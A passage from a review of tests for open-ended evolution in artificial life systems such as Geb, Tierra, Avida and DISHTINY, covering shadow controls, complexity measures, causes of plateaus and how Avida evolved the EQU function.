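Channon is right that passing the test should not depend on an extrapolation. But Maley's main complaint does not depend on these two models. The statistics measure how long components last and how many there are, and a system can score well on both without producing anything interesting.

Urmodel 4 also showed that a test based on the age of components may miss innovation. When hosts and parasites evolve against each other, a successful adaptation provokes a counter-adaptation and soon becomes useless. Components then disappear early because evolution is fast. Maley suggested counting young components that spread faster than chance would allow. A low score on the standard test is therefore only moderate evidence that innovation has stopped, especially in a system with many rivals.

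### Geb and the repaired shadow

Channon's own system, Geb, has the best claim of any artificial system to passing the test. Up to 400 agents live on a 20 × 20 grid, and each has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genome. An agent can move forward, turn, kill the agent in front of it or try to mate with it. Its inputs come only from the networks of nearby agents. The experimenter sets no goal and awards no points. An agent reproduces by mating, and it dies when another agent kills it or a newborn takes its place.

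Channon tracked the growth rules that agents used, because Geb genomes can differ without producing different networks. Each network could have at most 20 neurons, so the number of different rules in use could not grow indefinitely. Geb could pass only if its surviving rules kept getting older on average while new rules still became established. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a 1998 footnote but had never observed it.

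Channon ran Geb 20 times. The paper reports a typical run, which lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Its total and mean activity rose much faster than the shadow's, and its new activity stayed positive. In the last million steps, about 27% of the real run's activity values were above 320,000, while fewer than 3.5% of the shadow's were above 280,000. Three runs went differently. The population nearly died out in two, and in the third the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population, which had room for only one or two species at a time.

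Having passed the test, Channon looked for faults in it and found two:

- The shadow drifts. It starts as a copy of the real population, but after millions of random births and deaths the two have little in common. The shadow then no longer indicates what chance would do to the *real* population.
- One very old component can dominate the mean. Imagine 50 components, of which one never dies and the other 49 never live past 10 steps. After a million steps the mean is about 20,000 and still rising, though 49 of the 50 are newcomers. The median, the middle value, never exceeds 10.

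Channon therefore added the median to the test and rebuilt the shadow. Every 1,000 steps, the program overwrites the shadow with a copy of the real population, then runs the two separately until the next check. A component gains a point if only the real run has kept it, loses a point if only the shadow has, and gains nothing if both have. A component present in the real population at ten checks and in the shadow at seven scores 10 − 7 = 3. A useless component gains and loses points equally often on average, so its score fluctuates around zero.

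This wandering also provides a threshold. The lowest score in any run shows roughly how far chance can lower a component's score, and chance should be able to raise a score by about the same amount. No score in Channon's runs fell as low as −30, so a component counted as adaptive once its score reached 30.

In a new set of 20 runs, Geb passed the stricter test too. Total, mean and median activity kept growing, and new activity stayed positive, in all but five runs. The population nearly went extinct in three of those five and stagnated in the other two.

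### Attempts to fool the revised test

Stout and Spector (2005) tried to break the revised test by applying it to systems that nobody would consider lifelike. Their populations drifted at random, had a fixed goal, or had a goal that changed at regular intervals. The test classified none as unbounded. With simple goals, Stout and Spector found a trade-off between innovation and persistence. To score well on both, a system needs goals that always require something new but never make old adaptations useless, and few simple rules would achieve that.

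Stout and Spector's result makes an accidental pass unlikely, and they credited much of the test's robustness to the repaired shadow. Maley's models are not counterexamples, because they used the original kind of shadow. But Stout and Spector looked only for false passes and did not measure how often the test fails a system whose useful components appear and disappear quickly.

### Five steps, and a limit on complexity

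In 2024 Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, combined these methods into a sequence:

1. Check whether total activity keeps growing. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Build the resetting shadow and calculate a score for each component.
3. Classify the system as unbounded if new activity stays positive while total and median activity keep growing.
4. Raise the physical limits, such as memory or population size, and check whether maximum diversity or complexity rises each time.
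5. Measure how quickly it rises.

Step 4 is included because diversity can't grow forever in any finite system, including life on Earth. Researchers can instead test whether the limit on diversity rises whenever they give the system more room.

According to Channon, Geb and an ecosystem simulation by Peter-Paul Pichler were the only artificial systems that had passed step 1 by 2024, and only Geb had passed step 3. Geb also passed step 4, because its most complex agents became more complex as Channon enlarged the world and allowed more neurons.

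Step 5 was much less encouraging. Channon measured an agent's complexity by the number of genome sections that help build its network, roughly its active genes. This number grew only as the logarithm of the limits on world size and neurons per agent, so doubling both the world's width and the neuron limit added fewer than two genes. If the trend held in a world 80 million squares wide, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents of up to 160 million neurons each, the most complex agent would have about 53 active genes. Nematode worms, mice and humans each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. A system can therefore pass the strictest available test of continuing adaptation and still have no realistic prospect of producing anything as complex as a worm.

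The newest application of the procedure shows how much the shadow control matters. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran the first three steps on ToLSim, a simulated world of agents that eat one another. They completed 20 runs of two million time steps each. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. Without the shadow, the eight runs that seemed to grow without limit would have looked promising, but none of the 20 passed step 3, and new activity was almost always zero in every run.

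De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye and recommend a more systematic method. Their components were single values of inherited traits, such as a speed of 3, and they suggest that ToLSim might do better if they tracked individuals or species instead.

### Choosing the components in advance

Every version of the test requires researchers to decide beforehand what they will count. If evolution then produces a new kind of thing, the test will not count it directly. Bedau and colleagues call this the emergence problem. They think it may be less serious than it sounds, because someone counting only cell types would still have noticed the origin of multicellular life as a burst of activity among cell types. They saw no such burst in Echo and concluded that higher-level innovation was probably not occurring there.

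The argument holds as long as a new whole changes which of its parts survive. It is weaker when organisms use old parts in a new way. If agents began to cooperate using genes they already had, the list of genes might not change.

Researchers can add measures designed for one system. Channon and colleagues describe how researchers studying Stringmol, a simulated chemistry of self-copying strings, began with general measures and then wrote special ones to analyse innovations in an arms race against parasites. This approach works well after someone has noticed an innovation, but a forecaster who wants warning of a new kind of ability needs the measure before the ability appears.

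### Four separate measurements

Dolson and colleagues think it is unproductive to ask whether a system is open-ended or not, and they treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. Their toolbox, MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), replaces the single verdict with four numbers. Before calculating them, a filter discards every component that has no descendants a set number of generations later. The measurements are:

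- *Change* is the number of surviving components that were not among the survivors at the previous check.
- *Novelty* is the number that were not among the survivors at any earlier check.
- *Complexity* is the largest number of useful instructions in any surviving genome. To find them, the program replaces each instruction in turn with a blank and sees whether fitness falls.
- *Ecology* measures how varied and evenly balanced the survivors are. The formula is −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is each component's share.

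Suppose A and B survived the filter at the last check, B, C and D survive it now, and C had also survived it much earlier. Change is 2, because C and D were both absent last time, but novelty is 1, because only D is new. A population that cycles through the same few forms would score well on change and zero on novelty. The ecology score is 2 bits for four equally common types, but only about 0.24 bits if one type makes up 97% of the survivors and the other three 1% each.

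The filter is easier to build than a shadow, but some lineages survive it by chance. In a population of 1,000 equally fit organisms, chance alone will eventually leave only the descendants of a single individual, but the median time for this is about 2,000 generations. With a shorter filter, several lineages can survive without any adaptive advantage. Channon objects that persistence is not evidence of adaptation until someone has compared it with chance. Dolson and colleagues accept that the filter doesn't remove chance entirely and consider this mostly an advantage, since random drift can contribute to evolution. Channon's objection is stronger if the question is whether adaptation continues. Chance survival matters less when comparing two similar populations under the same filter.

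The complexity count can also miss useful instructions when they are duplicated. If a genome contains two working copies of a routine for adding numbers, blanking an instruction in one copy changes nothing because the other still works. The count therefore leaves out both copies, and a robust genome can look simpler than a fragile one that does the same things.

### Lasting components and new capabilities

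Geb shows how little activity statistics can reveal about capabilities. The early part of its history is easy to follow. In every run, the first species to dominate consisted of agents that turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. They took their inputs from others of their own kind, so they kept each other moving. The agents that came next turned to face the circling ones and held their direction while attacking. Channon could explain how one of these worked because its network was unusually small. Most had many more neurons and connections, and all attempts to understand many of them in detail failed. Channon could say only that the species that followed shared features with earlier ones but were different.

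Geb's pass is good evidence that new growth rules kept appearing and selection kept preserving them, but it does not establish that the agents kept acquiring new abilities. Some rules may have added an ability, while others may have improved an existing one or, as in Evita, done the same job equally well. Geb's statistics may even have kept rising while no new kinds of capability appeared. In 2024 Channon still listed as an unsolved challenge the creation of a system that passes the test and shows increasingly complex behaviour that people can readily see.

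The statistics also miss any capability that brings no advantage, and many unplanned capabilities could be of this kind. Channon acknowledges that the procedure has this limitation, and the MODES complexity count shares it because it is based on losses of fitness.

An AI system that never deletes old agents from its archive would need a different count. If nothing leaves the archive, nothing leaves the shadow either, so every component's score stays close to zero however capable the newest agents become. Researchers could instead count how often the search builds on each agent, compared with how often it would if it chose agents at random. This would be closer to Bedau and Packard's original idea of measuring use. Researchers would still have to test the agents directly to learn what they can do.

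## Why Tierra, Avida and similar systems level off

Activity statistics can show that a system has levelled off, but not why. Researchers have proposed at least five causes, and most of the evidence comes from Tierra and Avida.

### Parasites, hosts and cheats in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote one self-copying program by hand and released it in Tierra to see whether it would diversify, as animals did in the Cambrian explosion. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, compared memory to living space and processor time to energy. The memory, or "soup", held 60,000 instructions. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the programs took short turns running. Once the soup was 80% full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue for deletion. Random mutations changed instructions both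 in the soup and during copying.

Programs could write only in their own memory, but they could read and run one another's code. To jump to another piece of code, a program gave a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of a numerical address. The system then looked for the nearest pattern with every 0 and 1 swapped, including inside other programs.

The ancestor had 80 instructions. It found the markers at its start and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved that much memory, ran its copy procedure and released the copy. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 copies filled the soup.

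A single mutation can turn this program into the parent of a parasite. The ancestor marks its copy procedure with 1100 and its own end with 1110. If an error changes the third digit of 1100 to a 1, the program finds an end marker too early, calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. The offspring has no copy procedure and can't reproduce alone. But when it searches for one, the nearest match may be in a neighbour, and it then copies itself by running the neighbour's code. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed.

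Ray found these types across several runs:

| Type | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copy procedure |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, while 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Exploits resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
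| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only next to similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Takes control as it passes between social programs |

Only one of the fifteen 51-instruction parasites that Ray tested against a resistant host could invade it. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct by taking over their processors. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, that code loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyper-parasite from then on. The remaining populations were genetically similar, and social programs evolved in them that caught and passed on one another's jumps. Cheats then settled between these programs and intercepted the jumps.

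Ray's longest runs executed up to 2.86 billion instructions, with processor time shared so that neither long nor short programs had an advantage. Genomes stayed 80-odd instructions long while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million more executed instructions, genome length jumped to between 400 and 800. Ray had not seen these populations later shift to a much larger or smaller range of genome lengths.

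Two communities died out after their genomes grew longer still. The mutation rate per instruction had stayed the same, so longer programs had more errors per copy. At the rates Ray usually set, an 80-instruction program averaged roughly 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, while a 1,000-instruction program would average 0.4 to 1. Ray suspected that hardly any of the long programs could still copy themselves accurately.

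New genome sizes kept appearing in long runs. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 sizes, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. But a new size or method does not necessarily bring a new way of living. In one run, programs that had lost their end marker measured the distance from their start to a marker in the middle and doubled it. The method was ingenious, but the programs still used it to find their length.

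### Information in Avida's genomes

Avida, which Tierra inspired, gives experimenters more control over what evolution favours. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) placed 3,600 programs on a 60 × 60 grid whose opposite edges joined. Each program had 100 instructions from a set of 28. Each instruction had a 1 in 100 chance of being miscopied, so an offspring had one mutation on average. The programs interacted little, but they could fetch numbers from the environment and received extra processor time for performing certain computations on them.

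Adami and colleagues wanted to measure how much information a genome contains about its environment. They reasoned that an instruction carries such information if changing it harms the program. Their approximate formula for complexity is

C = ℓ − Σ H<sub>i</sub>, with H<sub>i</sub> = log<sub>28</sub> N<sub>i</sub>

where ℓ is the length of the genome and N<sub>i</sub> is the number of instructions, out of 28, that could stand at position i without seriously harming the program. If only one instruction works there, H<sub>i</sub> is 0 and the position adds 1 to the total. If all 28 work, H<sub>i</sub> is 1 and the position adds nothing. If five work, it adds about 0.52. A 100-instruction genome in which 40 positions allow only one instruction and 60 allow any therefore has a complexity of 40. Random code that does nothing scores zero, however long it is.

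The researchers compared the dominant genomes before and after one evolutionary step, 203 generations apart. After they corrected for interactions between positions, complexity had risen by about six instructions, from 49.4 to 55.0. When they left beneficial mutations out of the calculation, the increase was only 3.0. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though every version of the calculation showed one.

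Adami and colleagues argue that complexity in this sense must increase in a fixed environment. Selection removes mutations that destroy useful information, because they lower fitness, and spreads mutations that add it. The argument requires a large population that reproduces asexually, and programs whose fitness does not depend on their neighbours.

This reasoning rules out a lasting fall in complexity, but not a plateau. A genome of 100 instructions can't have a complexity above 100, and its complexity will stay well below that if the environment offers little useful information. Adami and colleagues write that "simple environments spawn only simple genomes". Complexity can also drop if the environment changes and some genes become useless.

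### Rewards and environments that run out

In Avida, most of the information that is useful to a program comes from the list of rewarded computations. Once programs perform everything on the list, they can still become faster, but selection no longer favours new computations. This is why the Avida runs with nine logic operations level off.

Tierra had no list of rewards, and it levelled off too. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs over a run of six billion instructions. Standish matched the programs against each other in pairs and grouped those that behaved identically, which left 26 types, then estimated what fraction of all possible genomes would behave like each type. A smaller fraction meant a more complex type.

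Genomes grew from 80 to 526 instructions during the run, but their complexity did not increase. The hand-written ancestor had a complexity score of about 70, the highest of all 26 types, and every type that first appeared after two billion instructions scored below 44. Most of the added length was therefore padding. Standish points out that the run was not especially long for Tierra and that complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused code. The score also depends on how identical behaviour is defined, here as getting the same results in contests between two programs.

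Standish suggests that Tierra and Avida level off because their programs quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. A chemistry experiment supports this. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith on RNA molecules that evolve in a test tube with a supply of the enzyme that copies them. Almost regardless of the starting molecule, evolution ends with a small one, about 200 bases long, that is good at being copied. RNA does far more in living cells, so evolution more likely stops there because the test tube is simple than because RNA can do no more.

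Researchers have tried to enrich the environment in both Tierra and Avida. According to Standish, Avida's programs became more complex over time when experimenters rewarded them for a series of arithmetical tasks. Ray tried to do without prescribed tasks. According to a magazine report from the California Academy of Sciences, Ray thought the main challenge was to create a sufficiently complex environment, and estimated that a single computer able to hold one would cost 300 million dollars. Ray planned to use a worldwide network of donated computers instead. According to *Evolution of Complexity*, this version of Tierra started with the digital equivalent of a multicellular organism with two types of cell. Standish describes the early results as mixed. The organisms stayed multicellular instead of reverting to single cells, but they did not grow more complex.

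The network result is only weak evidence against Standish's explanation. A network may be very complicated, but programs will evolve to encode information about it only if that information helps them copy themselves.

### Innovations that replace earlier ones

Ray had good reason to expect that Tierra's environment would not run out of new opportunities. Each program's environment includes the other programs, so every new way of living gives others something to exploit or resist. The early history of parasites and hosts fits this expectation.

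Maley accepts that Tierra produced ecological innovations but argues that, after the first parasites, these mostly drove earlier species extinct rather than opening up unused resources. As a result, species replaced one another but diversity grew little. Maley adds that Tierra runs out of free space during its start-up phase. The ancestor's descendants fill the soup after 400,000 instructions, about 0.014% of the way through Ray's longest run. From then on, a program can gain space only if another loses it. On Earth, by contrast, most sunlight goes unused, so a species that finds a new way to use it need not displace another.

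In one experiment, Ray switched off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest remained. When Ray repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 15 sizes of host survived alongside it after 35 million instructions. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that when hyper-parasites drove parasites extinct in other runs, they also removed something that had kept the hosts diverse.

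Maley describes how Tierra levelled off, but explains less well why no later innovation opened up a new resource. Tierra has only two resources, memory and processor time, and the ancestor program already used both. A richer world might have offered other resources, though the programs might have been unable to use them.

### What the programs can express

Ray argued that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because instruction sets like Tierra's can in principle carry out any computation.

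Taylor replies that what an organism can compute matters less than what it can sense and do. In Tierra, a program can read its neighbours' code but can't change it. The processor that interprets the code lies outside the soup, where mutations can't reach it, so evolution can't alter what an instruction means or add a new sense. Taylor thinks such systems mostly produce "more-of-the-same" innovations, such as more efficient code. Echo has the same problem, because its agents can perform only the actions that its designer defined.

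Taylor contrasts Tierra with von Neumann's self-copying pattern, in which every part, including the machinery that reads its description, consists of cells in the same space as its neighbours. In principle, evolution can therefore change any part of it. But mutations can also break its copying machinery, so Taylor would let the environment do the copying at first. As a starting point for experiments, Taylor recommends a scheme by the biologist C. H. Waddington, in which organisms form part of one another's environments and some mutations rewrite the genetic program instead of only changing its settings. Taylor also suggests giving structures several properties at once, so that a part that evolved for one purpose might later serve another. These ideas are plausible, but Taylor's paper reports no experiment showing that they prevent a plateau.

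Ray (1994) had already tested part of this idea in *Evolution, Complexity, Entropy, and Artificial Reality* by running evolution with four instruction sets. Three of them came out of meetings in 1992 at which, according to *Four Artificial Worlds*, the participants could not agree on how to improve the original. *Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds* compares eight runs of each set. The sets differed in how far and how fast programs became more efficient, and in whether the programs changed gradually or in jumps, so the choice of instruction set clearly affects evolution. But efficiency was judged by how short the self-copying programs became, which does not show whether any of the four sets made new kinds of ability possible.

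### Runs that stop too early

Some plateaus may be temporary. Anyone who had stopped the slowest of Ray's long Tierra runs after a billion executed instructions would have concluded that genomes stay about 80 instructions long and missed the later jump to several hundred.

Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, in *The Boundedness Illusion* (2018), tested this possibility in Avida. They rewarded programs for 77 logic tasks and counted up to ten repetitions of each. Ten populations evolved for 200,000 generations from the same ancestor. The researchers then fitted two curves to each population's fitness, w, on a logarithmic scale, where t is time and a and b are constants:

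- w = at/(t + b) + 1, which approaches a ceiling.
- w = (bt + 1)<sup>a</sup>, which slows down but never stops rising.

The curve with a ceiling fitted far better in all ten cases. The researchers then took the most common program from each population and ran it ten more times for another 200,000 generations. Seventeen of these 100 runs, from five of the ten populations, passed the predicted ceiling. The most extreme run reached a fitness about 24 million times higher than its predicted ceiling. Fitness can rise this much because a single new task can double it, and repeating the task can multiply the reward many times over.

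This is a serious problem for classifying a system by the curve that best fits its history, as Dolson and colleagues recommend for the MODES measurements. The better-fitting curve was wrong at least half the time. The 83 runs that stayed below their ceilings are only weak evidence for the method, since the ceilings were supposed to hold forever and the researchers had only doubled the time.

Wiser and colleagues also argue that no population can have an absolute ceiling below the highest fitness that another has reached. All ten populations descended from one ancestor through an unbroken chain of working programs, so any of them could in principle mutate back to that ancestor and then follow the path of the most successful population. The argument is sound, but the path back might pass through programs so unfit that no population would complete it in a realistic time, which means a population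 could still have a ceiling in practice.

Longer runs won't end every plateau. In Avida, fitness under a fixed list of 77 tasks must have a maximum, even if these populations were far from it. In Standish's Tierra run, the later types were less complex than the ancestor, so the run was not just progressing slowly. Larger worlds may help more than longer runs, but in Geb they added little complexity.

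### Novelty, complexity and adaptation in DISHTINY

The evidence for these explanations concerns different kinds of plateau. Standish measured complexity, Wiser and colleagues measured fitness, Maley focused on diversity, and Taylor wanted new kinds of ability. Progress on one can stop while progress on another continues.

*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) tracks several of these measures in one population. Its system, DISHTINY, is a grid of cells that collect a resource and use it to reproduce. A new cell can join its parent's group or start another. Cells in medium-sized groups collect more of the resource, so selection favours simple multicellular bodies.

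The researchers evolved 40 populations for 101 three-hour periods, or "stints", and chose one for close study because its groups had a distinctive asymmetrical shape. They took the most common genome in its main lineage after each stint and examined it in three ways:

- For novelty, they watched videos of its growth and classified its body form by eye.
- For complexity, they counted the instructions whose loss lowered fitness, as MODES does.
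- For adaptation, they ran 20 contests against the population from the previous stint and recorded a gain if the newer genome won at least 18.

They found ten body forms. Sometimes the measures rose together. At stint 15, for example, groups began to grow as horizontal bars. This new form was fitter than the previous population, and the number of signals and other states its cells used rose from 6 to 17. But another new form was less fit than the population before it in every test. A later form lost most of its complexity, going from more than 30 important instructions to fewer than 10, yet one genome of that form gained fitness in every test.

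The measures also peaked at different times. Complexity reached its highest value, 48 instructions, around stint 39. A form with a delayed second spurt of growth appeared at stint 45 and was fitter than its predecessors. Total genome length was still growing near the end of the experiment, jumping from about 800 to about 1,500 instructions at stint 93. Someone who tracked only complexity would have reported a plateau before either of these later changes.

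Moreno and colleagues caution that the later fall in complexity may be partly an artefact. Later programs ran more slowly, so fixed-time contests covered fewer steps and became less sensitive to small differences in fitness. The researchers also describe one population, which they picked for its appearance, so the study can show that the measures sometimes diverge but not how often.

### Separating the causes

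Digital evolution allows a direct test of most of these explanations. An experimenter could save a population that has levelled off, make many copies of it and give each group of copies one change: more time, more memory, new rewards, a resource that only a new ability could unlock, or an interpreter that mutations could alter. Whichever change restarted growth would point to the cause, as long as the experimenter used the same measures throughout.

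Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. Wiser and colleagues ran Avida for longer, Channon enlarged Geb's world, and Ray changed Tierra's instruction set. Because they used different systems and measured different things, we can't tell from their results which factor matters most. In 2026, De Pinho and Sinapayen ran ToLSim to test whether it levelled off, but they did not enlarge its world to find out why.

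Two pairs of explanations would be hard to separate even in a well-designed experiment. In Avida, a fixed list of rewards is nearly the same thing as an environment with little information. In Tierra, whether an innovation can open a new niche depends partly on what the instructions allow programs to do.

The explanation that the environment is too poor currently has the broadest support, because it can account for the plateaus in Avida, Tierra and test-tube experiments. The explanation that the representation is too limited rests more on analysis than on experiment, but it would be more discouraging if true. A system that generates its own tasks could at least postpone a plateau if new rewards are enough to restart growth. But if programs also need new ways to sense and act, more tasks of the same kind would only make them better at what they already do.

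## How complex abilities are built from simpler ones

Rewards for simple tasks can help digital organisms acquire much harder abilities. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this in Avida with a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". A program that performs EQU reads two 32-bit strings and outputs a third, with a 1 wherever the inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the shorter inputs 1100 and 1010, the output would be 1001.

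EQU is difficult because only one of Avida's 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build every other logic function out of nands, and EQU takes at least five, plus instructions to fetch, move and output the numbers. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

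The researchers rewarded nine functions with extra processor time. The reward doubled with each additional nand that a function requires:

| Function | Fewest nands needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program could earn each reward once in its life, and only if all 32 bits were correct. Rewards for different functions multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none.

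Each population started as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but perform none of the functions. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing, which left plenty of room for new code. Offspring had 0.225 mutations on average. The populations evolved for 100,000 updates, enough time for almost 16,000 generations of the ancestor. The results depended heavily on which functions earned a reward:

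| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row had more chances to evolve EQU than those in the first. Their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter, so they produced 21.5 million genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. The difference between 0 and 23 successes in 50 runs is far too large to be luck, though it doesn't prove that EQU can never evolve under the last row's conditions.

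### One lineage, step by step

Lenski and colleagues took the most common program at the end of one successful population's run and traced it back to the ancestor through every intermediate form. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent, which gave 344 steps. EQU appeared at step 111, a little over a quarter of the way through the run. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it.

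Step 110, one of the most harmful, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genome. One of them produced an offspring with a further mutation, which created EQU and destroyed AND. The lineage had lost a twofold and a fourfold reward and gained a 32-fold one, so its processor time was now about four times what it had been two steps earlier.

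To test whether the lineage had simply been lucky to survive step 110, the researchers reversed that step's harmful mutation in the first program with EQU. EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been necessary for this version of it.

They then blanked each of the program's 60 instructions in turn, as the MODES complexity count does, and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor, 26 had evolved before step 111, and only one appeared at that step. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of the 35, so the last mutation completed a mechanism that had largely evolved for other purposes.

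In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before it was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) tested the effect more broadly by comparing unrestricted populations of digital organisms with populations in which harmful mutations were not allowed. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements that evolution could not otherwise reach.

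### Sudden appearance after long preparation

In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. Someone who tested the case-study lineage only for EQU would have recorded failure for 110 steps and then complete success.

This suddenness is partly due to the scoring, which counted an output with 31 of 32 bits correct as a failure. But partial credit might not have revealed much of the preparation either, because many of the instructions that EQU would need were being used to compute other functions, whose outputs did not have to become more like EQU's.

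Tests of the simpler functions would have been more informative. The parents of the first EQU programs could perform between four and eight of the eight simpler functions, with a median of seven, so a forecaster could have treated a rising count as a sign that EQU was within reach. To judge how reliable that sign is, the forecaster would also need to know how often populations with seven functions failed to evolve EQU. When language models suddenly gain an ability, evaluators can likewise ask what they could have measured beforehand.

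The experimenters explicitly rewarded EQU, so it was not an unplanned capability, but the experiment still gives some idea of what happens to abilities that nobody rewards. Most of the mutations that produced EQU also broke another function or slowed copying, and 20 of the 23 would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward, so without one it would usually have disappeared soon after it arose.

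### Many routes to the same ability

No single simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each of the eight simpler functions in turn, then for each of the 28 possible pairs, and ran ten populations in each of these 36 environments. EQU evolved at least once in every environment. Even when all nine functions earned rewards, each simpler function was missing from the parent of at least one of the first programs to perform EQU.

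The routes also varied in length. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a program that performs EQU, but the successful lineages took between 51 and 721 steps. The first EQU programs relied on 17 to 43 instructions, though the figure of 17 is an undercount because that program had some redundant code.

This makes the ability easier to predict than the route to it, though the replay experiments in the next section show how much a population's history can matter. It also means that blocking one prerequisite is an unreliable way to prevent an ability from evolving. In these experiments, removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions reduced the success rate from 46% to 34%, and that difference could be due to chance. Ten populations per environment were too few to show which functions helped most. The researchers also didn't test removing three to seven of the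 eight simpler rewards, so we don't know how many can be removed without preventing EQU from evolving.

### Was the outcome built into the rewards?

An obvious objection is that the experimenters set up the steps that evolution then followed. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) describes Avida as something close to a search designed to discover EQU. Programs can use any of the eight simpler functions to build EQU, and performing each one at least doubles a program's fitness.

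Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their results confirmed this, because EQU never evolved when simpler functions were not rewarded.

This result is a good answer to the researchers' question of whether mutation and selection can build a feature with dozens of necessary parts. The rewards specified neither the code nor the order in which functions should appear. But we can't infer from the experiment how often useful intermediates exist in other problems, because the researchers chose functions that programs can build from one another and gave larger rewards for harder ones. Many hard problems may not have similar intermediate steps or rewards.

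Nelson and Sanford did 20 runs without any rewards. Mutation alone produced seven of the eight simpler functions, each in at least 12 runs, but never produced XOR or EQU. These seven functions stayed rare. In populations of up to 3,600 programs, NAND was present in about 61 programs on average at its peak, and NOR in about two. Mutation can evidently produce most of the simpler functions without rewards, but rewards preserve and spread them, which makes it much more likely that one program will acquire several and build on them.

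A stepping stone must also bring a large enough reward for selection to preserve it against continual damaging mutations. Nelson and Sanford gave all nine functions the same small reward and counted a function as successful if at least half the population had it at the end. When a function raised fitness by 7.5% or less, selection neither established new functions nor kept existing ones from decaying. At about 20%, roughly half the functions succeeded. These thresholds would probably be lower in the EQU experiment, where mutations were only about a quarter as frequent.

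### Goals that lead into dead ends

Lenski and colleagues could reward intermediate steps because they knew how to build EQU from simpler functions. For a more ambitious goal, designers may not know the steps, so they usually reward whatever seems closest to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this often fails because the goal is *deceptive*, meaning that apparent progress leads to a dead end. In their example, a woven finger trap, pulling your fingers apart looks like the way out but tightens the trap, and you have to push them together first. Rewarding EQU alone caused a different problem, because it gave evolution no guidance until EQU appeared.

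A conventional algorithm might find a precursor to wings and, as Stanley and colleagues point out, discard it because it doesn't improve performance straight away. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers, such as a robot's final position.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared.
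3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ<sub>i</sub>), where μ<sub>i</sub> is the i-th most similar behaviour. This is the average distance to those k neighbours.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. Breed from the most novel candidates and repeat.

Suppose k is 2, so a robot's score is the average of the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment also squared the distances. A robot that stops 3 and 5 units from these neighbours scores (9 + 25)/2 = 17, while one that stops in a crowded corner, 1 unit from each, scores 1. The first robot is more likely to reproduce, even if it is farther from the exit. The algorithm checks whether any robot has reached the exit only to determine when to end the search.

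Novelty search can still lead to useful abilities because simple behaviours run out. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways. Once the archive contains most of them, a robot that stays upright for a few steps counts as novel.

In the maze experiment, a small neural network steered each robot using distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed to the exit. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They compared novelty search with rewarding robots for finishing close to the exit in a straight line, and with selecting parents at random. The harder maze had dead ends near the exit, and robots had to move away from it before they could reach it. These are the numbers of runs that found a solution within 250,000 trials:

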